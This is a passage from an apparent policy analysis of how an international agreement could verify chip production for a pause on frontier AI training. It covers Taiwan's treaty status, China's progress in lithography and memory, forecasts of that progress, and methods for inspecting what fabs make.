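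A treaty between states would therefore face a dispute over who signs for Taiwan. China would likely reject any text that treated Taiwan as a country. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, Taiwan's government would probably refuse to admit the inspectors, and the United States would probably support that refusal. Leaving Taiwan out would put TSMC's main fabs outside the treaty, which would defeat the treaty's purpose.

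A chip agreement could include Taiwan without treating it as a state, by following either of two precedents. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, a description that China accepted. The nuclear precedent is even closer. Taiwan has not belonged to the IAEA since the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. A chip agreement would also have to settle whether Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's fabs, which is a more sensitive question. Taiwan regards those fabs as important to its security, and SMIC, TSMC's Chinese competitor, would very much like to know what goes on inside them. Inspectors from neutral countries might be the only ones that both sides would accept.

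No agreed wording would help if China tried to take Taiwan by force. A war could destroy the fabs or leave them under the control of a government that had just broken with most of the other members. ASML and the American toolmakers could then refuse to support the fabs, but SMIC South's experience suggests that this might not stop production quickly, particularly if TSMC's engineers stayed.

### New plants outside Taiwan

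Governments that worry about Taiwan have been paying companies to build elsewhere. The analyst LaPedus quotes says TSMC is expanding 3 nm production in Arizona and may build a 3 nm fab in Japan. TSMC signed a ten-year deal in June 2026 to have Amkor package chips in Arizona, and plans to open its own advanced packaging plant there before 2029. SK hynix is building a plant in Indiana that should begin packaging HBM in the second half of 2028. Europe's subsidies have produced less. Shilov (2026) reports that ASML said it sold nothing in Europe that year.

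These plants give inspectors more places to visit, but they depend on the same supply chain. TSMC will run the same processes in Arizona as in Taiwan, with EUV machines from ASML and optics from Zeiss. Every delivery would appear in the same records, and a problem at Zeiss would hold up fabs in both countries. New plants therefore threaten monitoring much less than a new maker of lithography machines would.

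Some of the new capacity will be in existing buildings. The same analyst expects TSMC to convert part of a 28 nm fab in Taiwan to 3 nm. An agreement that exempted 28 nm fabs as harmless would need a way to detect such a conversion. The clearest sign would be a delivery of EUV machines to the site.

The new American plants would also weaken a safeguard for China. At present, a secret American production line for Blackwell accelerators would need packaging plants in Taiwan and memory makers in Asia. Tom's Hardware expects that companies will first be able to make and package accelerators in the United States, and fit them there with American-packaged memory, in about 2028 or 2029. After that, a secret American line would need far less foreign help, although it would still depend on ASML for EUV machines and, unless memory makers also move their fabs, on Asia for the dies inside the HBM.

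## How fast a second supply chain is forming

Control through suppliers lasts only as long as everyone has to buy from them. China is the country working hardest to stop buying, and it has more money and engineers for the task than any other state outside the American-led group. News about its progress is hard to interpret, though, because headlines use "breakthrough" for achievements that are many years apart. It helps to separate four stages:

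1. Prototype: a machine, or part of one, runs in a laboratory.
2. Usable chips: the machine prints chips that work, in small numbers.
3. Volume production: fabs run such machines every day at a speed and yield they can accept.
4. Independent supply chain: domestic companies also make the parts and materials, and can replace them without foreign help.

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines did not come out until 2019. The table shows roughly where the Chinese efforts stand as of December 2026.

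| Effort | Stage reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm accelerator dies at SMIC | Volume production, on imported machines | Low yields, foreign equipment |
| Immersion DUV machines | Past the first prototype, not yet proven in volume production | Speed, accuracy, reliability, foreign parts |
| EUV machine | Prototype | Optics, no working chips |
| EUV light source | Prototype of one component | Power, and the rest of the machine |
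| HBM | Huawei ships it, but no Chinese maker has it in volume | Volume, and an unnamed source |

### Accelerators made on imported machines

SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022, four years after TSMC started production at that node, and made them using only DUV machines. It is developing a 5 nm process the same way, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. The report cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

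The imported machines could print far more accelerators than China makes. By Fedasiuk and Torres' figures, one of ASML's immersion machines can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. At 80 exposures per 7 nm wafer, the 90 or so that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could handle 2.7 million wafers a year, or 225,000 a month. No fab would reach this ceiling, which assumes that the machines never stop and aren't used for memory or car chips. But Huawei would need only about 7,000 wafers a month to meet its reported 2026 target of 1.6 million accelerator dies, assuming the dies are H100-sized and 30 percent of them work. Lithography capacity doesn't seem to be limiting Huawei's production this year.

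Fedasiuk and Torres want much tighter controls on these machines, so they have a reason to stress what the machines could do. But their conclusion that China already owns enough of them to make millions of dies a year would hold even if their estimates were much too high.

### Estimates of output

Published figures for Chinese accelerator output differ severalfold, mostly because they count different things. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs will make fewer than half a million chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2026. *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (The Next Web, 2026) gives Huawei's own plans.

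| Who gives the figure | Year | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House committee | 2025 | AI chips that Huawei produced | At most about 200,000 |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | 2025 | Ascend accelerators shipped | 800,000 |
| Tang and Tran, citing other researchers | 2026 | Accelerators comparable to the H200 | Under 500,000 |
| The Next Web | 2026 | Huawei's target for Ascend dies | 1.6 million |
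| The Next Web | 2026 | Orders for the newest Ascend chips | Nearly 800,000 |

The fourfold disagreement about 2025 may be smaller than it looks. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the 800,000 accelerators contained TSMC dies that Huawei had stockpiled. At two dies per accelerator, this would have required up to 1.6 million dies. American officials thought Huawei had obtained more than 2 million, so the stockpile could have been large enough. Output from Chinese fabs alone could then have been close to the House committee's figure.

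The 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 two-die accelerators. The Next Web also reports that the orders for new chips come on top of a similar number of older ones, which would fit the target only if most of the chips had a single die. None of these figures is an audited count, and actual output may differ from the target.

Still, the target is large by the standards of a pause. At 0.4 H100-equivalents per die, and with a fifth of the dies lost in packaging, 1.6 million dies would provide about 510,000 H100-equivalents. The hidden project in *Plan A* is about that size, and an eighth of that compute could complete a frontier training run in six months.

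China's AI chip supply chain is small by world standards. Fedasiuk and Torres put its production at 1 to 2 percent of the American-led supply chain's capacity, while the Institute for Progress's comparison implies 2 to 5 percent. Its best chips are also closer on paper to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to Nvidia's current products, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training.

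Market share can be a misleading measure of how fast China's chip production is growing. Beijing has told customs officials to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200, so domestic companies could win nearly the whole market without making many more chips. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports, and some analysts expect domestic accelerators to take 90 percent of the market. At a September event, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by three quarters but admitted that it couldn't meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

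Goldman Sachs expects China to make 410,000 advanced wafers a month by 2035 against demand for 619,000, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. That would cut the shortfall from 92 percent of demand in 2025 to 34 percent. In the bank's model, SMIC adds capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month every year through 2031. These wafers are for all advanced chips, not just accelerators, but one year's added capacity would still be 33 to 55 times the 900 wafers a month that a 7 nm fab would need to supply a frontier run.

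### Memory from an unnamed source

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could keep production well below Huawei's target. If each die needs four stacks of HBM, 1.6 million dies need 6.4 million stacks, and every million stacks Huawei fails to get would reduce production by 250,000 dies.

No Chinese company made HBM in volume as of late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). China's two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are having a record year with other products. CXMT has a good part of what it needs to make HBM, because it makes DRAM, the kind of memory die that goes into an HBM stack. It still has to make the stacks reliably and in large numbers.

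Huawei ships accelerators with HBM that it calls its own, but Downing found no named source for the memory. A Chinese plant could be making it on a small scale, or Huawei could be using a stockpile of foreign dies. An inspector would need to know which, because a stockpile runs out, while a plant keeps producing and would have to be declared. Until somebody identifies the source, any estimate of how tightly memory limits Chinese accelerator production is partly a guess.

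### Domestic DUV machines

In July 2026 the tech news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The first customers are to be SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker.

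Five machines are few compared with the 130 that ASML expects to make this year. Reuters' source said they also need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, speed, reliability and how accurately each layer lines up with the last, over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has started to produce machines, but no fab has yet shown that it can make chips with them in volume.

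The machines also depend on foreign parts. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that some critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries from suppliers have limited output. Aishengna absorbed staff from SMEE, an older state-supported company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose machine SMIC has been testing since September 2025. That machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the investigation and Zeiss are both right, the lenses reached Shanghai indirectly, perhaps from secondhand machines, and it would be hard to get enough of them that way for 20 machines a year.

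Materials are another weakness. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). Even a fab that used only Chinese scanners would have to stop production if Japan withheld the resist and the fab had no stockpile.

Huawei coordinates the work in China. The Financial Times found that it invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs, which had been reluctant to try them. Progress is much faster outside lithography, in etching and deposition. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, writes that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in those two fields. But KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so outselling Applied Materials or Lam Research would be a harder test.

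### The secret EUV machine

In early 2025 a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine, part of a government effort that had been under way for about six years. The public did not learn of the machine until December, when Reuters published *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Foreign intelligence agencies may have known more than they published.

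The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it, and in August 2026 James still described it as a prototype that had made none. The main difficulty is the optics, because the team can't get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

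Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. Recruiters offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and at least one recruit received an identity card in a false name and found old colleagues working under aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk. The parts come from older ASML machines and secondhand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the buyer. Some come from Nikon and Canon despite export restrictions. (ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, and it denies a suspicion raised in 2026 that one got there anyway.)

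Reuters based its account on people who knew the project, supported by patents, recruitment notices and auction listings. The case helps show how far suppliers can be relied on to reveal a secret chip programme. ASML knew where its new machines were going, but it had much less control over old parts and over what its former employees did. European privacy law limits how far it can track those employees. However, a laboratory with one machine is much easier to hide than a fab, and news of this one still leaked.

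Another developer, the start-up Langdao Silex, founded in 2024, demonstrated an EUV light source in October 2026. Its output was just over 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. The company says 90 percent of the components are domestic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company expects to need three to five years to commercialise the technology. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. A complete machine would also need optics, stages that move the wafer with nanometre accuracy, and years of work with a fab.

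South Korean specialists were unimpressed. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, as saying that a Korean company could describe its own light source for inspection tools in equally grand terms. Ahn suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

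### Forecasts

The most careful public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), written with a group called The Substrate. It estimates when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, starting from the assumption that China will take as long as ASML did.

The forecast uses two methods to estimate when China will reach milestones such as 7 nm production with domestic DUV machines. The first adds the time the global industry needed to the year China began. Global development of DUV machines started in 1988 and led to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding those 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second method matches China's best machine to an older ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype seems roughly comparable to ASML's technology of 2007, and ASML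 needed 8 to 11 more years to reach 7 nm, which gives 2033 to 2036.

| Method | DUV machines for 7 nm | EUV machines for 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Time ASML took from a similar machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are best treated as a starting point, as the forecast recommends, because ASML is almost the only example. China has some advantages as a latecomer. For example, it can skip the xenon light sources that ASML tried before switching to tin. A state fund is also looking to spend $48 billion on chips, including lithography. AI could shorten the work by writing control software or replacing some experiments with simulations. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss had when EUV development began, and Chinese fabs have less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC did.

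AI seems the best reason to expect earlier dates. Nothing in ASML's history is comparable, and AI systems have improved quickly even since June. But much of the remaining work is physical, such as polishing mirrors and running test wafers.

Other forecasts vary widely. UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years but no viable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and EUV machines at a pre-commercial stage. Patel's prediction conflicts less with the AI Futures Project's than it appears to, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

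The July news about Aishengna makes the early end of the AI Futures Project's forecast range more believable, and the early 2030s now look like a reasonable guess for DUV. Some coverage treated the news as a refutation of the forecast, which was then a month old, but five machines that need more testing do not amount to large-scale commercial use at 7 nm.

### Did export controls slow China down?

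One reading of this evidence is that the gap remains wide and the controls worked. China has no EUV machine that makes chips, and its accelerator output is a few percent of its rivals'. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind (Tom's Hardware, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). Chinese insiders agree that the controls hurt. Reuters' sources said that restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. In a February 2026 article in a Chinese journal, leaders of the country's chip industry called the industry "small, fragmented and weak" and asked for a pooled national effort to build a Chinese ASML, according to TrendForce.

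The other reading is that the controls sped up the growth of a supply chain that no foreign supplier can reach. The Next Web argues that they united China's chip industry around Huawei. In 2019, the year Washington blacklisted it, Huawei set up an investment company that has since put money into more than 60 Chinese chip firms. Huawei's founder says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. Tang and Tran argue more cautiously that each new condition on sales may shorten the period of Chinese dependence that gives the controls their force.

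The behavior of Chinese fabs is the best evidence for this second reading. China wanted its own lithography machines long before the controls, and SMEE had been working on them since 2002. But fabs that could buy from ASML had no use for worse machines, and SMEE sold almost none. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run one in its fab. SMIC now tests them because it can't count on getting ASML's. A toolmaker needs a working fab to find its machine's faults, so this change probably matters more than the extra money.

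Both readings can be true, because controls can reduce the number of chips China makes in the 2020s and bring forward the year it can equip a fab by itself. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so the size of either effect is uncertain. Relaxing them might not reverse the second effect. When the United States allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026, Beijing limited the imports and reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips.

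### How long supplier control could last

If the first reading is right, governments could use suppliers to govern new Chinese fabs for another five to ten years at 7 nm, and until about 2040 for processes that need EUV. If the second is right, they might have until about 2030 at 7 nm. Either period could be shorter than the halt MIRI proposes, which might last for decades.

Both estimates also overstate how well factory control would work, because they are about commercial success, and a state making chips for one forbidden training run doesn't need that. If Aishengna's five machines each exposed only 50 wafers an hour for 70 percent of the time, they would together support about 1,560 wafers a month at 7 nm, well above the 900 needed to supply a frontier run within a year. Nobody has shown that the machines can align layers accurately enough for 7 nm. If they can, building only five a year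 wouldn't prevent a state from supplying such a run.

The same holds for EUV. Suppose that ASML's 160-wafer-an-hour machine has a 300-watt source, and that speed falls in proportion to power. A 15-watt machine would then expose 8 wafers an hour. If it ran 70 percent of the time and each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures, it could support about 270 wafers a month, compared with the 180 that a frontier run needs on an H100-class process. No such machine exists, and an early one would break down far more often. Still, the designers of a pause should worry about when China can make usable chips with its own machines, which may be long before those machines threaten ASML's sales.

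China's imported machines would remain a problem even if its own programmes failed. Published counts differ. The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, while Fedasiuk and Torres write of several hundred immersion machines in the country. China is still buying more, and accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Foreign suppliers' remaining influence over these machines comes from maintenance, which the machines need about every six months and which ASML often provides on site. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cut off that service. That would show how much the fabs depend on it, but it would also give them another reason to switch to Chinese machines.

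### Independent but inspected

China could build an independent supply chain and still declare its toolmakers and fabs and let inspectors in. Japan enriches uranium and reprocesses used fuel in its own plants, and the IAEA inspects them. But if China made its own machines, other countries could no longer threaten to withhold them, and foreign suppliers would have no delivery records showing where the machines went.

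In a declared Chinese supply chain, Aishengna would report each machine with a serial number, a buyer and an address, as ASML would. Inspectors could compare its figures with those of the companies that make its lenses, light sources and wafer stages. This would be more work than checking ASML against Zeiss because, by the industry leaders' count, China has more than 180 companies that make fab equipment. The evidence would also be weaker, because the Chinese state could tell a toolmaker and its suppliers to leave out the same machine, whereas ASML and Zeiss answer to different governments. Inspectors would therefore need to visit the toolmakers' assembly halls and count the machines.

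China might find such an arrangement easier to accept than one its rivals could enforce by stopping deliveries. It would also be easier for China to withdraw, because its fabs would keep running without those deliveries.

In an undeclared supply chain, a Chinese toolmaker could send machines to a fab that no foreign company had heard of. Aishengna is already closer to this kind of secrecy than to openness. It belongs to two state-owned shareholders, has no website and has published nothing about its operations. The public learned what it makes only when unnamed people talked to reporters. The EUV laboratory was even more secretive. It used false names, and its teams didn't know what the others were doing.

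The timing of an agreement would therefore matter a great deal. If China declared its lithography machines now, inspectors would have to account for a handful of domestic machines and find several hundred imported ones. By the end of 2027 there could be 25 domestic machines. By the mid-2030s there could be hundreds, and inspectors would have to rely on China's own count of those built before they arrived.

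## Checking what a declared factory makes

Inspectors with a complete list of lithography machines would know which fabs could make accelerators, but not which ones did. To learn that, they would have to account for each fab's output. No treaty inspectors have done this in a chip fab, so the methods come from proposals, nuclear and missile inspections, and records that fabs already keep.

### Records that have to agree

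Each wafer carries an engraved number, and the fab's software logs every machine the wafer passes through. An owner who controls the software can change the log, but other companies keep their own records of what enters and leaves the fab.

| Record at the fab or packaging plant | Who else has one | What a mismatch could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers received | Wafer supplier | Wafers started off the books |
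| Mask sets | Mask shop, if it is a separate company | A design the owner didn't declare |
| Machine logs | Toolmaker, where it services the machine | More exposures than the declared wafers need |
| Scrapped wafers and dies | Disposal or recycling company | Good products reported as scrap |
| Dies shipped | Packaging plant | Dies lost on the way |
| HBM received | Memory maker | Accelerators packaged off the books |
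| Packaged chips shipped | Server assembler, data-centre operator | Chips that never reach a declared data centre |

Suppose a fab starts 101,000 wafers in a month and declares 100,000. The wafer supplier's invoices would show the other 1,000. The lithography machines' exposure counts would show them too, though less clearly. At 80 exposures per wafer, the declared wafers need 8 million exposures and the hidden ones another 80,000. But fabs strip and repeat exposures that come out misaligned, and a small rise in repeats could produce the same increase.

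The owner could instead declare all the wafers and report 1,000 good ones as scrap. Inspectors would then ask to see the scrap, so the owner would need 1,000 substitutes with the right numbers and patterns. This check works only if the fab keeps its scrap until inspectors have counted it and watched it being destroyed. Test wafers need a separate account. Fabs use them to check machines and often polish and reuse them, so an owner could record product wafers as test wafers.

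Inspectors could also estimate the most a fab could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests. This would expose a large understatement of production but not a small one, because a fab with machines for 120,000 wafers a month might truthfully report starting only 100,000. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes how nuclear inspectors check a site's layout as well as its accounts. In a fab, inspectors would look for undeclared exits from the overhead track, such as a bridge to the building next door.

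### A material balance

A material balance compares what entered a site with what left and what remains. Advanced wafers spend 14 to 20 weeks on the line, so a fab that starts 100,000 a month has roughly 400,000 in progress. One month's account might look like this:

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| In store and on the line at the start | 420,000 |
| Plus blank wafers received | 100,000 |
| Minus finished wafers shipped | 96,000 |
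| Minus scrap that inspectors counted | 2,000 |
| Minus wafers in store and on the line at the end | 421,000 |
| Unexplained loss | 1,000 |

The missing wafers are 1 percent of a month's wafer starts. If they carried H100-class dies, they would be enough for about 30,000 accelerators, nearly half the number needed for a six-month frontier training run.

Whether inspectors would notice depends on how accurately they count. The smallest loss they could reliably detect is about

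smallest detectable loss = 3.3 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained loss at an honest fab. The factor of 3.3 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Suppose that each count of the wafers in the building is typically wrong by 0.1 percent, or about 420 wafers. With one count at the start and another at the end, σ is about 590, and the smallest detectable loss is nearly 2,000 wafers. A loss of 1,000 would set off the alarm only about half the time.

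Inspectors could do better than this because they can count wafers one by one, whereas nuclear inspectors often have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, which always leaves some error. If machines read the number on every wafer and σ fell to 30, inspectors could detect a loss of about 100 wafers, or 3,000 accelerators. That is enough to protect a limit at the frontier, but not MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since 32 wafers could supply the accelerators for a run of that size.

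The account gets much less precise once the fab cuts its wafers into dies. Suppose that 20,000 of the wafers carry dies the size of the H100's. They hold about 1.26 million dies, working or not, so each percentage point of yield equals 12,600 dies. If an honest fab's yield varies by 2 points from month to month, inspectors who only compared shipments with the expected yield couldn't reliably detect a loss below 83,000 dies a month, which is more than a frontier training run needs. Over a year the random swings would partly cancel out, but inspectors still couldn't reliably detect a loss averaging less than about 24,000 dies a month. A new process would be harder to check, because its yield changes quickly as engineers improve it.

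These error and yield figures are assumptions, since fabs don't publish the real ones. But they give a strong reason to count the rejected dies instead of estimating how many there should be. Working dies and rejects must add up to 1.26 million, so an owner who removed good dies and called them defective would have too few rejects. If the owner left good dies in the reject bin to collect later, inspectors could find them by retesting a random sample. If 2 percent of the rejects worked, a sample of 150 would include at least one working die 95 percent of the time.

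A rejected die may still be useful to a covert project, though. Nvidia sells H100s with some processing units switched off because few dies that large come out perfect, and a covert project could accept more faults than Nvidia's customers would. Inspectors should therefore have all rejected accelerator dies destroyed, including those that genuinely failed testing.

### Counting again at packaging

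A second count at the packaging plant would expose dies that disappeared on the way there, but not dies that the owner removed before the fab's own count. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a separate check on those dies, because a secret packaging line would need it for most accelerators.

A Blackwell accelerator uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose memory makers report sending 800,000 stacks to a plant, enough for 100,000 accelerators, and the plant reports 90,000 finished accelerators and 5,000 ruined ones. It should have 40,000 stacks left. If those stacks are missing, the plant may have made another 5,000 accelerators, or somebody may have taken the memory to a different plant. Inspectors would have a reason to investigate even without knowing the fab's yield.

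The two counts are most useful when they come from different companies, preferably under different governments. TSMC makes and packages Nvidia's dies, so it could falsify both counts. Samsung could too, since it can make the processor die and the HBM and package them together. Inspectors would have to do more of the counting themselves at those companies. They would also need another method for accelerators that use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

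After packaging, the sender and receiver both need to record each transfer until a declared data centre installs the chip. Scher and Thiergart recommend a chain of custody like this for the whole supply chain. They warn that a state could fake ordinary serial numbers, so they prefer chips with a built-in secret key or physical fingerprint. Crates could carry tamper-evident seals with unique identifiers, like those IAEA inspectors use on nuclear material. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that governments could test such mechanisms now by using them to enforce export controls.

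### Telling an accelerator from a phone chip

Even a perfect count of wafers would not reveal that a factory was making AI accelerators and declaring them as other chips. SMIC, for example, makes both Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B accelerator at 7 nm, according to Patel and colleagues.

Die size is the easiest difference to see. A wafer holds about 63 dies as large as the H100's, or about 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, so an inspector could tell the two wafers apart without a microscope. The masks also differ, because one exposure prints a single H100-sized die or several phone dies. Each new design needs its own mask set, so an inspector who sealed the mask store and recorded every withdrawal would know when the fab changed products.

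A cheat could avoid large dies by splitting an accelerator into several small ones and joining them in the package. Inspectors would then have to look at the circuits. An accelerator has large areas of repeated circuits for matrix arithmetic, and one that uses HBM has thousands of closely spaced memory connections along its edges. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples partway through production to check that chips include any security features an agreement requires. The same samples would let inspectors see the circuits before upper layers of wiring covered them.

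Design files are less helpful than they sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the official text of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, warns that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from its design file. Contracts may also forbid the foundry (a fab that makes other companies' designs) to analyse the file. The rule therefore uses the process node, which a foundry knows, and an estimate of the number of transistors:

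transistors = transistors per mm² that the process can make × die area in mm²

At an assumed density of 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a 100 mm² phone chip has 14 billion transistors and an H100-sized die has 114 billion. The rule's basic limit of 30 billion falls between them. The limit applies to the whole package, so four small dies of 28 billion each would together exceed it. A foundry that sees only one of those dies needs the packaging company to report the total.

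Gaming graphics cards and large server processors can exceed the limit too. Inspectors could test the finished chips to see how fast they do matrix arithmetic. A January 2026 rule already requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check the performance of certain chips before they can go to China (Federal Register 2026). Inspectors would have to choose which chips to test themselves, because the owner might hand over a phone chip and keep the accelerators.

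### Watching the gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in the other. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Monitoring at the two sites lasted 13 years. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

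Votkinsk could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One SS-25 stage looked much like an SS-20 stage, so the Americans had to tell a legal product from a banned one made in the same place. They measured vehicles and containers, X-rayed missile canisters and could open a few canisters each year. They could ignore anything too small to hold a missile stage.

Guards at a fab would need to search bags, waste bins and spare parts as well as trucks, because even a small container could hold many dies. The standard carrier for moving wafers holds 25, and a person can lift it. Filled with H100-class wafers, it would contain nearly 800 working dies. A thousand bare dies would fit in a one-litre carton.

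The shape and size of a missile stage reveal much of what it is for, but a closed carrier of phone processors looks the same as a closed carrier of accelerators. An X-ray at the gate might find undeclared wafers, but inspectors would have to open the carrier and examine the dies to learn what they do. Gates are therefore useful mainly for checking how many wafers leave. If every wafer has to leave through two monitored doors, an owner who has falsified the scrap records still needs a way to get the undeclared wafers out.

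### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The closest thing to an output declaration now in force is a US rule from January 2025, issued in response to cases like the TSMC dies found in Huawei's accelerators.

A foundry or packaging company that exports a processor chip made at 16/14 nm or below must treat it as a controlled data-centre chip, unless an approved or authorised company designed it. This requirement also doesn't apply if an approved packaging company vouches for the chip's transistor count, or if the foundry vouches for the count and packaged the chip outside China and other restricted countries.

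The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple. Designers from Taiwan and many American allies can be authorised without that approval for a limited time if they have no Chinese parent company. For each authorised designer, the foundry must fill in an identity-check form and report every quarter the product names and quantities of the controlled chips it sold them.

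A monitoring body would want very similar reports, but covering every chip designer. The foundry doesn't have to file them for approved designers, so TSMC can leave out the chips it makes for Nvidia. That exemption makes sense for a rule meant to catch dishonest customers, but it means the reports can't be used to count the world's accelerators, or even TSMC's.

The rule also does not provide for inspections inside the fab. BIS depends on what companies report, and CSIS doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule effectively. Still, the rule has changed what foundries do. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China, even plants that belonged to approved companies.

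The rule remains in force, but BIS has delayed one of its stricter parts. Designers had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval to keep their authorised status. That April, BIS moved the deadline to December 31, 2026 in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). Designers who apply by then can remain authorised for 180 days while they wait. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the related AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits on chip exports to most countries, but the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found that it had not yet formally done so as of mid-2026.

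### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, cameras and interviews with employees, as highly feasible within a year. By "high" feasibility they mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. But they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. They rate tracking raw materials and components through the supply chain as less feasible, and estimate that it would take one to three years of work.

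Wasil and colleagues are more cautious about the details. They think the expertise for fab inspections exists, but somebody still has to decide what standards to inspect against. They also warn that chipmaking is so complicated that inspectors without very specialised knowledge could miss a violation. Many people with that knowledge work, or have worked, for the inspected companies or their competitors, so a neutral team could be hard to recruit.

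*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford, examines the related problem of how a buyer or a foreign government could know that nobody had tampered with a chip during design or production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips. The paper covers the integrity of chips, not how many a fab makes, so it doesn't settle whether a material balance would be accurate enough. Its findings would matter if an agreement relied on security features built into new chips, because a fab could make the declared number and still put a back door in each one.

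These judgements support starting with wafer counts, scrap checks and cameras, which need little new technology. They give much less support to the idea that inspectors could account for every die within a year. A trial at one willing fab would provide better evidence, particularly about how much yields and scrap vary.

### Trade secrets

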